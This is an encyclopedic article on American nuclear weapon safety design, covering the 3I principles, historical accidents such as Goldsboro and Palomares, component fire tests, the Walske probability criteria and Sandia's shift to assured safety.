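# Nuclear weapon safety design principles and whether they transfer to other systems

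## What nuclear weapon safety has to prevent

Nuclear weapon safety design is the engineering that keeps a nuclear weapon from exploding by accident. American designers rely on three principles, called the 3I principles, which Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico turned into a weapon architecture between about 1968 and 1972. Isolation means keeping any energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts that would respond to it. Incompatibility means that only a signal unlike anything an accident produces can let that energy through. Inoperability means that in a severe accident an essential part of the weapon fails permanently before the isolation does. A fourth principle, independence, means that the safeguards should have no weakness in common, so that one still works when another has failed.

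These principles guard against nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear weapons, defines this as any sudden release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds (about 1.8 kilograms) of TNT. This threshold is very strict, since one kiloton, the top of the range that the department's *Glossary* (2020) labels "very low", is about half a million times as much.

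An accident can do serious harm without causing a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons contain conventional high explosive, which can scatter plutonium if it burns or blows up. Designers have separate measures against this, such as explosives that barely react to shock or heat, and a heat-resistant shell around the plutonium. The 3I principles are meant to prevent the nuclear explosion itself.

### The steps to a detonation

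The deliberate detonation of a US nuclear weapon begins with an order from the president, who alone can authorise its use. The order reaches the crew of a bomber, submarine or missile silo as a coded message. The crew then sends the weapon a prearming signal, which releases the safety devices that would otherwise block the later steps. Arming readies the weapon so that its fuze, which determines when the weapon explodes, can operate the firing system. The firing system sends electrical energy to the detonators, which simultaneously set off the high explosive. The blast squeezes the nuclear material until a runaway chain reaction starts.

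The detonators at the end of that chain respond to electricity from any source, whether or not the president has given an order. If a fire or a crash delivers the right kind of energy to the right place, it could bypass the earlier steps and have the same result. Accident safety is therefore mostly about the last few steps, where the human decision has already been converted into an electrical current.

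### Always and never

Designers must ensure that a nuclear weapon always works when the president has authorised its use and never detonates otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never rule. War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming it as a dilemma. Feaver's version concerns command as much as hardware. Deterrence seems to require certain retaliation even after a surprise attack, while political control requires weapons that stay inert without a lawful order.

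In hardware, the conflict appears in how the switches in the firing circuit are wired. Suppose, for illustration, that a switch closes on command 999 times in 1,000. A single switch then causes one dud in 1,000 attempts. Three in series cause about three duds, but stray current has to get through all three. Three in parallel, where any one completes the circuit, almost eliminate duds but give stray current three possible paths. No arrangement of the same switches reduces both the number of duds and the risk from stray current.

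In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Weaver describes how the Army objected in the late 1950s when Sandia's designers wanted an additional safety switch on ballistic missile warheads, because the switch would make the warheads less reliable in the Army's view. Three decades later, a panel of outside experts reviewed the arsenal for Congress and found that Cold War programmes had given priority to military requirements, such as the most explosive power for a given weight, and had treated safety as less urgent (House Armed Services Committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, 1990). The panel called military effectiveness and safety "somewhat at odds" and thought the right balance between them would shift with the strategic situation.

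"Never" is also not an absolute guarantee. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without promising that the event will not occur. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the current order for the agency that builds the weapons, includes the same qualification. Both departments instead hold designers to numerical limits on probability, which go back to the Walske criteria of 1968.

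### From separate parts to sealed weapons

For roughly the first decade, the "never" half was easy to satisfy because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. In 1945 technicians assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes the electrical safeguard used after assembly. A green plug shorted the circuits to keep the bomb safe, and before release the crew swapped it for a red plug that completed the circuits.

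Later bombs carried the nuclear material in a removable capsule. It travelled in its own container, called a birdcage, and a crew member usually inserted it into the bomb during the flight. If the aircraft crashed before that, the high explosive might go off, but there could be no nuclear detonation. In 1950, a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque with the nuclear material still separate from the bomb body. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, called separable weapons "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety", because the weapon did not physically exist until it was assembled.

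No later method has been as simple as that, but the capsules had drawbacks. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, lists several: the services had to keep track of loose nuclear material, workers received more radiation, and inserting a capsule in flight was delicate and could go wrong. The main drawback was that the method worked only for bombs, because nobody could insert a capsule into a ballistic missile in flight. Plummer and Greenwood put more weight on time. As fear of a surprise attack grew, the services wanted weapons ready at once, and last-minute assembly took too long.

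In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons, which packaged the nuclear component (the "pit") and the high explosive together. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and protected the nuclear material from the weather, but they gave up the protection of keeping the two parts separate. A sealed weapon is complete from the day it leaves the plant, including in storage and transport, and only its electrical system keeps it from detonating.

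Two kinds of device took over the job. The first was the ready/safe switch, which held a gap open in the circuit until the crew moved it from "safe" to "ready". Many of these switches had a small motor powered by 28-volt direct current from the aircraft. The second was the environmental sensing device, usually an accelerometer or a barometer, which closed its part of the circuit only after it detected the acceleration or change of altitude expected in a real delivery. This was a reasonable safeguard because a warhead in storage never undergoes a missile launch. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reported that these sensors first appeared in warheads in 1958 and were retrofitted into existing weapons from 1959 to 1961.

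Both devices, however, responded to conditions that an accident can also produce. As Weaver explained, a loose wire or short circuit in a damaged aircraft could feed 28 volts to the switch motor just as the crew's control did, and a crew member could knock the control by mistake. A sensor that detects falling responds the same way whether the crew released the bomb or it fell out of a disintegrating aircraft, as happened over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

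### Normal and abnormal environments

Safety engineers divide the conditions a weapon may meet into normal and abnormal environments. Normal environments are those planners expect in storage, transport and operation, and the weapon must remain safe and fully reliable in them. Abnormal environments are accident conditions, after which the weapon need not work but must still be safe.

Normal conditions can be harsh. The Department of Defense's examples include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit (about minus 118 to plus 68 Celsius), a jolt of ten times the force of gravity during a missile launch, and the shock of a container being dropped two inches. Its examples of abnormal conditions include an aircraft or vehicle crash, a lightning strike, a fire on a ship and a hit from a bullet. Each type of weapon has a document called the stockpile-to-target sequence, which describes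 the route from the depot to the target and the physical conditions along it, and defines which conditions count as normal and which as abnormal.

Separating normal from abnormal environments makes the always/never problem easier where it is hardest. The designer has to satisfy both requirements in a normal environment, but only "never" in an abnormal one. The designer can therefore let an accident ruin the weapon, provided that it does so in a way that prevents a nuclear detonation. Inoperability depends entirely on this freedom.

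Normal conditions follow from planned handling, so engineers can list them and test a weapon against them. But Weaver considered it impossible to plan for every accident scenario, and a weapon protected only against listed accidents may not be safe in one that nobody foresaw.

### Safety, reliability, security and use control

Nuclear engineers use "safety" more narrowly than most people do, to mean protection against accidents and honest mistakes. For example, if lightning strikes a weapon during loading, the current must not reach the firing circuit.

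Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers intended. If a component deteriorates with age and makes a warhead a dud, the warhead is unreliable but may be no less safe. The Department of Defense distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail. A long record of components working well is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave in a fire.

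Security keeps people away from the weapon. It includes guards, fences and the two-person rule. Under this rule, at least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to notice a wrong action by the other.

Use control is meant to stop a person who gets that far from setting the weapon off. Its best-known device is the permissive action link, a lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The lock has to resist a person who can think and try again, but a fire may melt it, so a weapon can have an excellent code system and still be dangerous in a crash. According to Donnell's history, a military commission concluded in the late 1950s that the new sealed weapons needed better safety, but most of the modest changes that followed were directed at deliberate misuse by an enemy or an insider and left the hardware's behaviour in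 accidents much as it was.

Officials use "surety" to mean safety, security and control together, and some definitions add reliability. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the American nuclear community has no universally accepted definition. These parts interact. A sensor that responds only to the motion of a real flight serves both safety and control. But a tamper-resistant device adds hardware to the weapon, and the Department of Energy requires its safety study groups to check whether use control measures could make an accident worse.

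### One-point safety

The 3I principles control the energy that reaches the firing system, which in practice is mostly electrical. They cannot stop a bullet, a hard impact or a fire from setting off the high explosive directly, without an electrical signal, even if every switch in the weapon works as designed.

An explosion of this kind would most likely start at a single point, and a different requirement, called one-point safety, applies to that case. A weapon is one-point safe if, when its high explosive detonates from any single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. This probability is conditional on the explosive having detonated and doesn't include how likely that detonation was.

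Electrical barriers cannot improve this figure. It depends on the nuclear components and the explosive around them, which must be designed so that a lopsided detonation yields practically no nuclear energy. The Department of Energy's 2026 order requires weapons to achieve this inherently, without the help of a safing device, because a crash violent enough to detonate the explosive could also wreck a device meant to make the detonation harmless.

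The two kinds of protection leave a gap, because an accident might set off the explosive at several points at once without any signal from the firing system. In 2011 Donnell reported that no design requirement existed for this case in abnormal environments, although designers had to evaluate its likelihood and consequences. The 2026 order still lists "multipoint safety" among the improvements for researchers to pursue, and its numerical requirements cover only detonation that starts at a single point.

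### Who is responsible

The two kinds of protection roughly match a division of work between laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California design the nuclear explosive package, so one-point safety depends mainly on their work. Sandia, where the 3I principles come from, designs the arming, fuzing, firing and safety systems and integrates the whole weapon.

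All three laboratories work for the Department of Energy, which designs, builds, transports and dismantles the weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The Department of Defense (the "Department of War" in the 2026 order) has custody of them for most of their lives. Its military services write the safety rules for handling them, carry out periodic safety studies and certify the crews and equipment. The two departments share responsibility for the interface between a weapon and its aircraft or missile.

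This arrangement is partly deliberate. Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the laboratories were kept outside military control mainly so that safety would be given the same weight as wartime performance. The 1990 congressional panel doubted that the balance was right. Two of the three members of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the departments, came from the defence side, and the panel recommended that the Energy member chair the council whenever it discussed safety.

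## The accidents and tests that discredited the earlier safeguards

Sealed weapons relied on ready/safe switches and environmental sensors for safety. From the late 1950s until 1968, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept some armed B-52 bombers in the air, a practice called airborne alert, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. These flights led to more crashes involving complete weapons. The accidents exposed several faults in the older safeguards, and laboratory tests then showed that the problems were more fundamental than the accidents had suggested.

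### Goldsboro: a crash that imitated a bomb drop

On the night of 23 to 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert was refuelling over the Atlantic when the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The bomber carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons. Bickelman (1961), a Sandia engineer who went to the crash site, recorded in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* that the bomber lost 37,000 pounds (nearly 17 tonnes) of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot turned back towards the base, near Goldsboro, North Carolina, but lost control during the approach. Five of the eight crew survived and reported that, when they baled out, both bombs were still aboard and all the switches were at "safe".

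Before dropping a Mark 39 in a deliberate attack, the crew had to operate the ready/safe switch from the cockpit and pull a lanyard that drew the safing pins out of the bomb's arming rods. Once the bomb left the aircraft, the rods slid out and started its power supply. A parachute opened, a timer ran, a barometric switch detected the fall, and a switch in the nose sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground.

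Nobody pulled the lanyard over Goldsboro. According to a 1987 Sandia review, quoted by the historian of science Wellerstein in *The final switch* (2013), the pins could come out only horizontally, but the weapons bay twisted enough to pull them as the aircraft broke up. Bickelman found the holes around the first bomb's pins undamaged, which suggested that the pins had slid out much as they would in a real attack. The bomb then went through its normal sequence.

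| Component | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Ran 12 to 15 seconds, until impact |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Ready/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", but contacts never closed |

The first bomb landed upright, with its nose 18 inches (46 centimetres) deep in the clay and its parachute in the trees. The nose switch sent the firing signal on impact, but the bomb did not detonate because the ready/safe switch had kept the firing circuit from charging. A switch in the high-voltage part of the circuit was also at "safe", but it would have closed if the ready/safe switch had, because the current that moved it came through that switch.

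The sensors had worked correctly, because the bomb really was falling. Only the ready/safe switch reflected a human decision, and Sandia later replaced the switch's simple electrical command with a unique signal.

### How close Goldsboro came

Bickelman concluded in February 1961 that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner". Eight years later Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the same accident and was alarmed. His memo, *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*, responded to a popular account of the crash. Jones corrected several exaggerations in the account, including an inflated yield, but agreed with its main point. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to Weaver's summary of the memo, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up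 and fall had damaged or operated three of them. The memo became public in 2013, after the writer Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

The two documents largely agree on the facts. Bickelman also reported that the switch had prevented the first bomb from operating fully. An internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes gives both readings: some people could say that the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others that every switch but one had operated.

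The fairer reading depends on how likely that last switch was to close. It needed only a 28-volt signal, and an engineer in the film recalled "some 30-some incidents" in which a ready/safe switch had operated inadvertently. Without the total number of flights, this does not give a failure rate. Jones thought a short circuit to the arming line could credibly occur as an aircraft broke up, and in that case the bomb could have exploded with its full nuclear yield.

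In 1962, crews at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft that had been on alert and found the bombs' high-voltage ready/safe switches in the armed position. Stevens, whose division investigated, describes a seven-month search for the cause. A loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft had connected an obsolete, unused radar-heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's control box. Since this happened on an intact aircraft, a similar fault could plausibly occur on one that was breaking up, but no investigator reported that stray current had reached the switch at Goldsboro.

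Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had described the danger in similar terms in January 1963. According to meeting notes that Wellerstein reproduces, he said that in crashes in North Carolina and Texas, "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. He had a reason to stress the risk, because he was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without the president's direct order. But his description is close to the short circuit that Jones later described.

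The second bomb has caused more confusion than the first. It fell without a parachute and broke up in deep mud, and the recovery team found its ready/safe switch with the indicator pointing to "arm". Examination showed that the impact had wrecked the switch internally and that its contacts had never reached the armed position. The bomb had also hit the ground before its timer finished, so the high-voltage battery never fired and the bomb could not have detonated even with the switch armed. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, at first identified this bomb as the one that came closer to detonating in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). It corrected this two days later, after hearing from Schlosser. The Archive still considered the second bomb a warning, because the crash had turned the indicator to "arm" on the same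 kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

Accounts also differ on whether the second bomb's conventional explosive went off. People at the site first assumed it had, because the bomb left a crater five feet (1.5 metres) deep and nine feet (2.7 metres) across. The 1987 review also states that the explosive detonated. Bickelman's report is better evidence because it is based on the recovered parts, which all lay inside the hole in positions that ruled out an explosion. The official summary of the accident also states that the explosive did not detonate. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still buried there, and the Air Force bought the right to restrict digging on the land.

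### A fix that had not arrived, and one that did not hold

Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the Goldsboro bombs respond better. Stevens writes that it was in the supply pipeline as a kit for the Air Force to install, but that neither Sandia nor the military had a procedure for checking whether such kits reached the weapons promptly. After the crash, the Air Force took the remaining unmodified bombs of this type out of service until it had modified them.

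The modified switch was supposed to keep the low-voltage battery from starting while the bomb was at "safe". A few weeks later, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs with the modified switch. One bomb's battery started even though its switch was still at "safe", but the bomb did not detonate. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which oversaw the military's nuclear stockpile, suspected that the impact had shorted a cable and let the starting pulse bypass the switch. If so, a better switch alone would not have kept the battery from starting.

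### Bunker Hill: several hazards in one accident

On 8 December 1964, B-58 bombers were taxiing in an alert exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base, Indiana. One bomber was turning on an icy surface when jet blast from the aircraft ahead hit it, and it slid off the taxiway. Its landing gear struck a concrete light base and then a concrete manhole box, and the bomber caught fire. Portions of all five nuclear weapons on board burned. The contamination stayed close to the wreck.

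Wolfgang emphasizes that the weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Testing a part separately for cold, impact and fire reveals little about what a fire does to a part that is already frozen and cracked. Wolfgang credits the accident with creating the need for a systematic method of designing safety into a weapon, rather than designing it for particular environments. Donnell goes further, saying engineers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and unintended electrical energy can all occur in one accident, together or one after another, and possibly in the worst order.

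The official summary of Bunker Hill mentions impact and fire but no electrical fault. An accident three days earlier shows how electricity could also be a hazard. At a Minuteman missile silo near Vale, South Dakota, technicians checking the security system repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse, which fired a small rocket on the missile. The section carrying the warhead fell 75 feet (23 metres) to the silo floor. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a preliminary examination gave no reason to think that any of the warhead's electrical components had operated. Rocket engineers still feared that static electricity from the hoisting crane could cause a detonation during the recovery, so the crew insulated the damaged section and lifted it out in a nylon cargo net. Sandia warned in its report that an improper procedure might have left the warhead in a "more critical state" than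 the fall had.

### Palomares and Thule: plutonium without a nuclear explosion

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the coast of southern Spain, killing seven of the eleven people aboard the two aircraft. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. That number is Weaver's. The National Security Archive's 2014 account gives three, which must be wrong, because searchers recovered one bomb from the ground and another from the sea, leaving only two that could have exploded. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation home for storage.

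Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, killing one of its seven crew. According to the official summary, fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Other accounts add that their conventional explosive detonated. The Air Force ended airborne alert the day after the crash. The clean-up took four months and removed 237,000 cubic feet (about 6,700 cubic metres) of ice, snow, water and debris. Wolfgang notes that earlier accidents had contaminated only the immediate area, and that this accident and the one two years before were the only two to disperse nuclear material widely.

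Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, which is the result one-point safety is meant to ensure, but a handful of explosions is far too few to confirm a limit of one in a million. The electrical safeguards are a separate matter. Bob Peurifoy, who later directed weapon development at Sandia, judged that the danger of a nuclear detonation at Palomares had been similar to that at Goldsboro.

In 1958, as sealed weapons were entering the arsenal, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an inadvertent nuclear detonation a "negligible factor". Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that earlier assurances did not cover the new weapons. If the explosive in one detonated in a crash, he wrote, it would scatter plutonium beyond the reach of the blast, which might require an evacuation and a clean-up. The weapons at Palomares and Thule met the standard of no nuclear yield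 but still caused two international incidents. The remedy was the less sensitive explosive that Sandia and Los Alamos recommended in 1972.

### Grand Forks and Damascus: old weapons, new fires

By 1980 the ENDS architecture was eight years old, but many weapons designed before it were still on alert. Two accidents that September showed how dangerous this could be.

On 15 September an engine of a B-52 caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota, with nuclear weapons aboard. The fire burned for about three hours, but a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons bay until firefighters put them out. The weapons were not damaged, but their safety features played no part in protecting them.

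Four days later a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. According to Weaver, it fell about 70 feet (21 metres), bounced and struck the missile, causing a leak from a pressurised fuel tank. Crews could not prevent the fuel vapour from exploding eight and a half hours later. The explosion killed one person and seriously injured several others. Searchers found the warhead intact, with no release of radioactive material. Reviews at Sandia in the mid-1970s had already listed the B53 bomb, which shared its basic design with the Titan II warhead, among four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis.

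The Goldsboro accident had involved a bomber on an armed mission, but these accidents began with a dropped tool and an engine fire on a parked aircraft. Ending airborne alert had removed one source of severe accidents, but ground alert and routine maintenance remained.

### Thirty-two accidents and many more incidents

The official American count is 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, of which Damascus is the most recent. None caused even a partial nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense defines such an accident as an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that leads to any of the following:

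- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon or a radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or a radioactive component, including dropping one from an aircraft in an emergency
- a hazard to the public, actual or implied

Donnell describes the 32 events more narrowly, as those in which explosives detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. This description cannot be quite right, since the list includes Goldsboro, where none of these happened.

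Not all of the 32 accidents brought the country close to a nuclear explosion. In many of the early ones, the bomb's nuclear capsule was somewhere else, so a nuclear yield was impossible however violent the crash.

The list also leaves out events that came closer than some of those on it. Officials class a fire, crash or electrical fault as an "incident" if it does not damage the weapon or meet another part of the definition of an accident, and incidents are far more common. Accidents and incidents involved more than a thousand weapons between 1950 and 1968, although this figure counts weapons rather than events, as the official one does, so a single crash can add four or five to it. The 32 accidents on the official list do not include the Grand Forks fire. They also exclude a 1962 case in which a loose nut armed four Mark 28 bombs, because the Department of Defense did not consider it an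 accident. Stevens nevertheless considered investigations of such incidents highly important feedback for weapon designers.

The definition is based on harm and public hazard, which is reasonable for deciding when the military must send a response team and inform the public. But a safety engineer can learn more from an undamaged bomb whose switch has moved to "arm" unnoticed than from a bomb destroyed by fire.

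Incidents have continued since 1980. In 2008 a maintenance crew at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming entered a Minuteman III silo to investigate a faulty sensor reading and discovered that there had been a fire five days earlier, which nobody had noticed. Weaver lists the contributing factors: a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition, and a lot of duct tape on the missile's cables. It seems very unlikely that a safety study would have listed this combination in advance. The fire destroyed cables leading to the missile but left the warhead undamaged.

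### What fire and impact did to the parts

Designers before 1968 had considered accidents. Stevens reproduces six principles from a report that Sandia and its partner laboratories issued in October 1961. One relied on switches and heat-sensitive fuse links to isolate the detonators in an abnormal situation. Another called for "fail-safe" design, so that a component failure would make the weapon safe rather than arm it. But they lacked evidence that the parts would behave this way in a real fire or crash. According to Donnell, early safety rested on assumptions that had no technical basis.

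In 1968 Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president, set up a group under the engineer Stan Spray to test whether weapon components, including cables, printed circuit boards and switches, still blocked current after being burned, baked and crushed. Spray had co-written a 1963 report on the design of the weapons' electrical systems, which attributed six of 14 past mishaps to design errors. The group's results undermined three assumptions in particular.

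The first assumption was that a short circuit to ground makes the weapon a dud. If a damaged wire touches the weapon's metal case, the current should drain into the case and never reach the firing system. This is sound for a single fault in an otherwise intact circuit. In a badly damaged weapon, though, some short circuits led to further faults and left the weapon more dangerous. One reason is that a large current heats the wires that carry it, and they can burn through their insulation and touch other wires.

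Designers also relied on heat-sensitive fuses. They expected the solder in these fuses to melt at a certain temperature and run out of the joint, leaving a gap that current could not cross. But the melted solder could flow back and reconnect the wires, so a fuse that worked early in a fire could stop protecting the weapon later in the same fire.

Third, designers assumed that circuit boards, which use fibreglass and resin to keep electrical paths apart, would still insulate in an accident. But fire chars the resin, and the carbon in the char conducts electricity. A burned board could therefore connect two circuits it had once separated, even if no wire had moved.

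The tests showed other ways for electricity already in the weapon to reach the circuits that charge the firing system. Weaver reports that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, that circuit boards could melt and short to other places, and that an impact or a stray signal could force switches closed. A fire could also supply the power, because some weapons used batteries that start when heated. Sandia later mounted the charred parts on a display board for briefings to managers and defence officials.

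Donnell and Weaver do not say how often each failure occurred, so their accounts cannot show how likely a burning weapon was to detonate. They could still refute the old argument that fire or impact would disable the weapon before anything worse could happen, because it depended on the parts failing safely every time. Many damaged parts probably did fail safely, but others opened new paths for current, and nobody could predict which parts would do so. The engineers concluded that damage does not reliably make a system safer, and that a part can be trusted to protect a weapon in an accident only if it was designed for accident conditions.

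## Why engineers stopped relying on probability estimates

In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Department of Defense with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the Pentagon's limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. American designers still work to essentially the same limits. Sandia's engineers soon concluded that neither tests nor calculations could show whether existing weapons met the limits, and they began looking for a kind of safety that people could check without estimating a probability.

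### The Walske criteria

The criteria limit the probability that malfunctioning components cause a premature nuclear detonation. They apply to a weapon that has received no input except specified signals, such as those for monitoring it, and they set two limits:

- in normal environments, at most 1 in 10^9 (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime
- in abnormal environments, at most 1 in 10^6 (one in a million) per weapon exposure or accident

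Both limits hold until the weapon receives its prearming signal. Wolfgang explains that for a missile warhead, that signal was the acceleration of the launch. Walske's letter also set a looser minimum standard of 1 in 10,000 for the period between launch and the final arming signal.

The important change was in the units. A typical requirement before 1968 limited the probability of premature detonation to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and maintenance, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens, who became head of Sandia's new nuclear safety department that year, credits Walske with seeing what the wording could imply. If the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, then the risk for the stockpile was roughly

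10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

No politician could defend a one in a hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Sandia's designers had instead meant a chance of one in a million for each weapon involved in an accident. The new criteria adopted that limit for accidents and added a limit of one in a billion per weapon for everyday conditions. Multiplying the stricter limit across the stockpile gave a chance of one in 100,000, which Stevens thought was probably acceptable.

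Earlier figures had been even harder to compare. Weaver describes a military study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes. The study recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs. A second study put the probability at one in ten million over the lifetime of a stored weapon, but at one in five per decade for a hydrogen bomb loaded on an aircraft. Some agencies calculated the probability of a detonation once an accident had happened, while others also included the probability of the accident itself, which made the same weapon look much safer.

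Arguments about units continued after 1968. In July 1972, while the Army was contesting an adverse safety finding on its Safeguard antimissile system, its briefer showed Walske a slide with a weaker per-accident limit. Walske demanded to know how the limit had been relaxed. The briefer answered that the weaker figure covered the whole weapon system, and that the one-in-a-million limit still applied to the warhead alone.

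### What a clean record can prove

By the time Stevens took up the job, accidents had directly exposed 23 American weapons to fire. None had detonated, but this was weak evidence that the weapons met a limit of one in a million.

Suppose that every exposure had the same probability *p* of causing a detonation, and that the outcomes were independent. The probability of 23 exposures without a detonation is then (1 − *p*)^23. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a good record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

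(1 − *p*)^23 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.12.

The record therefore cannot rule out a 12 per cent chance of detonation per exposure, which is more than 100,000 times the limit. Even this bound is too low, because weapons often burned together, as five did at Bunker Hill, and so were not independent trials. If the 23 exposures had come from only eight fires, and either all or none of the weapons in each fire would have detonated, the bound would rise to about 31 per cent.

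The same formula gives the number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate a given limit. For small probabilities, this is about three divided by the limit.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

Tests of this kind usually destroy the hardware. Wolfgang estimated that verifying a failure probability of one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons. By the calculation above, even that estimate is too low. Peacetime experience doesn't help much with the limit for normal environments either. If 10,000 weapons all reached retirement without a detonation, the upper bound on the probability of a detonation would be about 3 in 10,000 per lifetime, which is 300,000 times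 the limit.

More money would not solve the problem, because a test provides evidence only about the conditions it reproduces. Three million identical fuel fires would provide little evidence about a weapon that is frozen, then crushed, then burned. Donnell adds that the laboratories lack the facilities to create some of the specified accident environments. The possible accidents are so uncertain, he argues, that no number of destructive tests would be enough. He concludes that engineers have to build safety in because they cannot "test-in" safety.

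### Calculated figures without data

An engineer who cannot test enough whole weapons to measure the risk might try to calculate it from their parts. The standard tool was the fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The analyst assigns a probability to each basic failure, multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that must happen together, and adds the probabilities of the alternative combinations. In the late 1960s Bell Telephone Laboratories was developing the method to estimate launch safety for Minuteman missiles.

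These calculations easily produced tiny numbers. If four failures must coincide and the analyst gives each a probability of one in a thousand, the result is one in a trillion, even if nobody has measured how often any of them occurs in a fire. Stevens's colleagues had to review contractors' fault trees with overall results such as 10^-11, although they knew no accident data could support such a figure.

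A fault tree also has to include every important route to the unwanted event. Stevens's department tested how hard this was in a study called Project HOTPOINT. The engineers drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, which an outside contractor could study without a security clearance, and gave it switching functions like those of early nuclear weapons. They then used an adapted reliability program on Sandia's fastest scientific computer to search for ways the circuit could become unsafe. The first runs suggested far too many potential failure paths for anyone to examine. Stevens called this the convincing event. The problem is harder for a burning weapon, because the fire changes the wiring, while the stove's wiring was known exactly.

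Some people at Sandia still wanted numerical estimates. Tom Brumleve, who had campaigned for years to reform the laboratory's safety work, proposed setting an acceptable level of national risk and dividing it among weapon deployment, nuclear testing and other activities. He also wanted to collect results from routine tests of stockpiled components and base statistical estimates on them. Those results would have improved the estimates for ordinary failures, but not for burned or broken parts.

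Stevens and Don Gregson, his counterpart at Sandia's California site, agreed not to attach probability estimates to nuclear safety analyses. One of Stevens's guidelines for a new safety design was that it should not depend on probabilistic arguments. He wanted engineers to put the safety hardware on a table, state how each item would behave in an accident, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

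He also changed the question the engineers were asking from how a system would behave in a fire to whether it would behave as they had predicted. Answering the first question required them to understand every part of the system. The second is easier because the designer can choose parts with simple, well-understood behaviour and make safety depend only on them.

### Assured safety

Sandia calls the result of this approach assured safety. Donnell defines it as isolating the detonation-critical components from energy that could set off the weapon (compatible energy) until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable. A detonation-critical component is one whose failure makes a nuclear detonation impossible.

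This definition describes the order in which events should happen in any accident, foreseen or not. It does not list accidents or include a probability. Several supporting ideas are meant to make that order believable.

Designers first write a safety theme, a short statement of how the weapon will use the 3I principles to stay safe, and then choose hardware to carry it out. A longer document, the safety specification, explains how the hardware fulfils the theme and meets the official requirements, including the numerical ones. The theme gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge and lets them check whether later hardware changes contradict it.

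Engineers use **first principles** to mean basic physical and chemical properties, such as the temperature at which a material melts, how well it conducts electricity and how much force it takes to pull it apart. A first-principles argument has to cover the whole protective action, including where the material goes after it melts, because the heat-sensitive fuses had shown that knowing the melting point is not enough.

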